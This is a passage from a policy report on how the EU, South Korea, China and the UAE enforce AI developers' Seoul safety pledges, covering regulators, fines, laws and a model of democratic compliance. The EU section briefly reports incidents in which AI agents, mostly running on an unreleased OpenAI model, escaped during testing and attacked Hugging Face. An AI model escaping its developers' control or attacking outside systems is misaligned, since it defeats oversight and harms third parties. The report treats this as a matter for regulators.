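The code requires more of a safety framework than the Seoul text does. Under the version in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must define its levels of risk in advance, justify them, and say which safeguards each level requires. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next level. The framework must be ready at least two weeks before the model goes on sale, and the developer must explain every later change. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, as under the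 Seoul text, but it must defend that decision to a regulator.

The code is weaker on openness. Developers send their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, but CSET found that they must publish summaries only in limited circumstances. Mistral, which has published no full framework, could have given one to the AI Office and satisfied the code while breaking the promise it made in Seoul.

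### What the AI Office can demand

Before 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office could ask companies for information but couldn't punish them for refusing. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the office gained on that date. It can demand documents. If those are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can examine the model itself, including the source code. It can then require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can also offer its own remedy, which the Commission can make binding.

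The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's *Article 101*, this applies to a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. The Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets the fine, and the EU's highest court can cancel, reduce or increase it.

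These penalties are large enough to change a company's decision. In the earlier example, a developer that skipped a safeguard to earn an extra $100 million faced an expected fine of $500,000 in California. If the developer had $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU could fine it up to $600 million. With the same 50% chance of being caught, its expected fine would be up to $300 million.

The Commission may impose much less than the maximum. It began investigating the social network X in 2023 under the EU's law on online platforms, and fined it €120 million two years later. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the data company Veeam says he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He adds that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a large fine.

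### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Some requests concerned copyright and training data. In others, the office asked the leading developers how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release.

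OpenAI and Anthropic replied, and on 6 November the Commission sent them further questions about the summer's break-ins. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had since changed (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that she lacked a complete picture. She told reporters that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

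The AI Office may also lack authority over those incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released. But OpenAI signed a code under which developers should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. No court appears to have settled the question.

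As of December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have fined a developer or ordered one to withdraw a model. That is not surprising after four months, especially since the European Commission calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice". In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several groups and researchers asked EU leaders to use the full range of penalties and to check developers' claims about their own tests.

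Checking those claims would take more staff. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit. Christoph cites a later report by Pour Demain, a policy group, that recommended at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

Outsiders also have few formal ways to start a case. The AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about developers' duties for general-purpose models, Help Net Security reports. But a business that builds a product on someone else's model can file such a complaint. Such a business could become a useful compliance constituency, because it may lose money if the model is unsafe. However, it depends on the developer for the model, so it also has a reason not to complain.

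France is an unlikely enforcer against Mistral. It has an institute that evaluates AI models but doesn't regulate them. In 2023 the French government joined Germany and Italy in arguing that developers of such models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. By then, a former French digital minister was advising Mistral. Having the Commission enforce the rules makes it harder for one country to protect its own company.

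### South Korea's gentle law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of very powerful models to identify and reduce risks and to prepare for accidents. It also gives the country's safety institute a legal basis. But the Act doesn't require companies to publish safety frameworks or follow the ones they have.

The safety duties apply to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and meet other technical criteria. Officials said in January that no existing model, Korean or foreign, qualified, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Naver and Samsung therefore had no new safety duties for their models when the law took effect, though larger models could qualify.

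The government also promised not to investigate or penalise anyone for at least a year. After that, it can fine a company up to 30 million won, but only if the company ignores an order to correct the problem. That is a trivial sum for Samsung, which might care more about public embarrassment because it sells phones and appliances under its own name.

Under its safety framework, Naver aims to assess risks every three months. Korea's Fair Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, could act if Naver or Samsung falsely told customers it was following its own framework. Such a case would resemble an American deception claim.

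Most of the pressure on the Korean government has come from companies that want less regulation. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) reports that 98% of 101 AI startups surveyed had no system for complying with the Act. An industry leader asked why Korea had to be first. Other critics want the Act to do more. In November 2026 the lawyer Kang Ji-won said it was unclear who had which duties, and that victims lacked a proper route to compensation when an AI system acted on its own and caused an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

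The Act applies to foreign companies too. Those above certain thresholds, such as a million daily users in Korea, must appoint a local representative. Officials expect this to affect only a few companies, such as Google and OpenAI, according to Cho (2026), in *Could you be fined for AI content?*

### China's regulators and its missing critics

China has several narrower AI rules, including one on recommendation algorithms from 2021 and one on generative AI from 2023 (The News International, *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*). The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, has the most direct power over developers. A company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The industry and science ministries and the police also have roles.

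Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI therefore face an assessment before release that American law doesn't require. But the official standard for the assessment mostly concerns political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. A model could pass and still be dangerously good at helping someone make a weapon. A national governance framework published in 2025 discusses such misuse and the loss of human control, but it is guidance without penalties.

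China's counterpart to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025. It is a network of universities, state laboratories and think tanks that represents China in talks with foreign institutes. Some of its members test models, but the association can't order a company to change its models.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, also made a domestic pledge to test their models and set up safety teams. They made it through an industry alliance close to the industry ministry. The pledge included companies that never signed in Seoul, but it lacks the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. Because of its ties to the ministry, the alliance could have more influence than a Western trade body if the ministry chose to use it.

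Independent groups in China can do much less. A campaign group generally needs official approval to register, and the authorities can close it. Since 2015 some environmental groups have been able to sue polluters in the public interest, and official consumer associations can sue over harm to consumers, but state prosecutors bring most public-interest cases. A group that thinks a developer has broken a safety pledge has no comparable right to sue. Judges also answer to the Communist Party in politically sensitive cases.

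Investor protection law may offer another way to enforce safety pledges. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so the city's securities regulator could act if either company misled shareholders by making a false statement about safety. Lacking a safety framework would not be enough on its own.

Chinese regulators often deal with companies in private, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that they have never raised the Seoul commitments with the three companies.

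### The Emirates regulate companies they control

The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to an Abu Dhabi government research council. G42 is formally a company, but its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and a brother of the president. He also chairs the emirate's council on AI. If G42 broke its safety framework, the officials best placed to punish it would be acting against a company chaired by one of their own leaders.

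On paper, G42 is among the strictest Seoul signatories, because its framework specifies when it would halt both development and deployment. But the Emirates have no opposition parties, the state restricts independent campaigning, and an employee who exposed a breach would take a serious risk. There is also no sign that anyone in the country has pressed the Technology Innovation Institute to publish its missing framework.

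The United States has more influence over G42 than any Emirati group does, because G42 needs American chips. Under American pressure, G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and sold its Chinese investments. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. In November 2025 the American government let G42 buy tens of thousands of advanced chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. These concessions show that G42 will make expensive changes to satisfy a foreign government. But the American conditions were meant to keep technology away from China, and the American government doesn't appear to have made chip sales depend on the Seoul commitments.

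### When elections help and when they hurt

*The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (Dai, 2006) argues that democracies keep their international promises more reliably than other countries only under certain conditions. Having free newspapers, independent courts and voters who can remove a government might therefore not be enough to make democracies better at enforcing AI pledges. Earlier research disagreed about whether democracies were more reliable, and much of it assumed that voters as a whole want the promises kept.

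Dai drops that assumption. As in her earlier model, some voters gain when the government complies and others lose. Elections make the government more responsive to both groups, so they favour whichever group has more electoral leverage and better information. Democracy therefore makes the government more likely to keep its promise or to break it, depending on which that group wants.

A simplified version adds one number, *e*, to the acid rain example. It measures how much the government's survival depends on elections, from 0 to 1. The government keeps its promise if *e* × (supporters' threat − opponents' threat) + *g* is above zero, where *g* is how much the government itself wants to comply. The figures are again invented.

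| Stronger group at home | What the government itself wants | Democracy (*e* = 1) | Dictatorship (*e* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of compliance, by 6 points | To break the promise (*g* = −3) | 6 − 3 = 3, so it complies | 0.6 − 3 = −2.4, so it doesn't |
| Opponents of compliance, by 4 points | To keep the promise (*g* = 3) | −4 + 3 = −1, so it doesn't comply | −0.4 + 3 = 2.6, so it complies |

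In the top row, voters force a reluctant government to comply. In the bottom row, a dictator keeps a promise that an elected leader would have to abandon.

The United States currently looks more like the bottom row, because developers have better information and more electoral leverage than the voters who want stricter rules. The balance could change if a disaster or a trusted watchdog made broken pledges easier to see.

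Dai's argument also helps explain why the EU's rules are stricter. Most of the companies that would pay for them are American and employ few people, and so few voters, in Europe. The opponents of compliance are therefore weaker there, except in France. American companies can still ask their own government for help. The US government criticised the code of practice in 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), and after the fine on X it barred a former EU commissioner from entering the United States.

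### Does enforcement punish open societies?

A company that breaks a safety pledge is more likely to get caught in an open society, because employees, campaigners and courts can expose it. If a competitor elsewhere can break the same pledge unnoticed, the company in the open society spends more on safety and may lose customers. Its government may then weaken enforcement to help it compete.

Governments already reason this way. South Korean officials, for example, said they might extend their one-year grace period on penalties, depending on international standards and market conditions. The temptation to put off enforcement is strongest when a government believes falling behind in AI would endanger its security, because it will then see delaying its own companies' models as dangerous.

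A company's obligations also depend on where it sells. The EU's requests went to companies in Asia as well as America, and a Chinese developer that wants European customers must follow the same law as OpenAI. CSET adds that training a leading model costs too much for a company to build a separate one for each market, so European rules could improve the models sold elsewhere. The rules work less well when a developer lets anyone download its model, since the developer may have no European office or income for the EU to penalise.

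Authoritarian governments can also be very strict when they choose. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's share offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due. The next year they limited children to about three hours of online games a week. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion over its handling of data. None of these decisions needed a lawsuit, a campaign or an election. If China's leaders decided that a model was too dangerous to release, they could probably stop it faster than any American state could.

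Those cases show what China can do to a company that has displeased its leaders, but the leaders may not want to enforce a pledge made at a foreign summit, and they can change their minds without explaining why. A developer's managers who expect to be punished for bad news could hide a failed safety test from Beijing as well as from the public. Foreign governments would find it hard to tell whether a Chinese company was keeping its promises, even if Beijing was enforcing them strictly. An American politician who wanted weaker rules could then cite China's silence as evidence that it was cheating.
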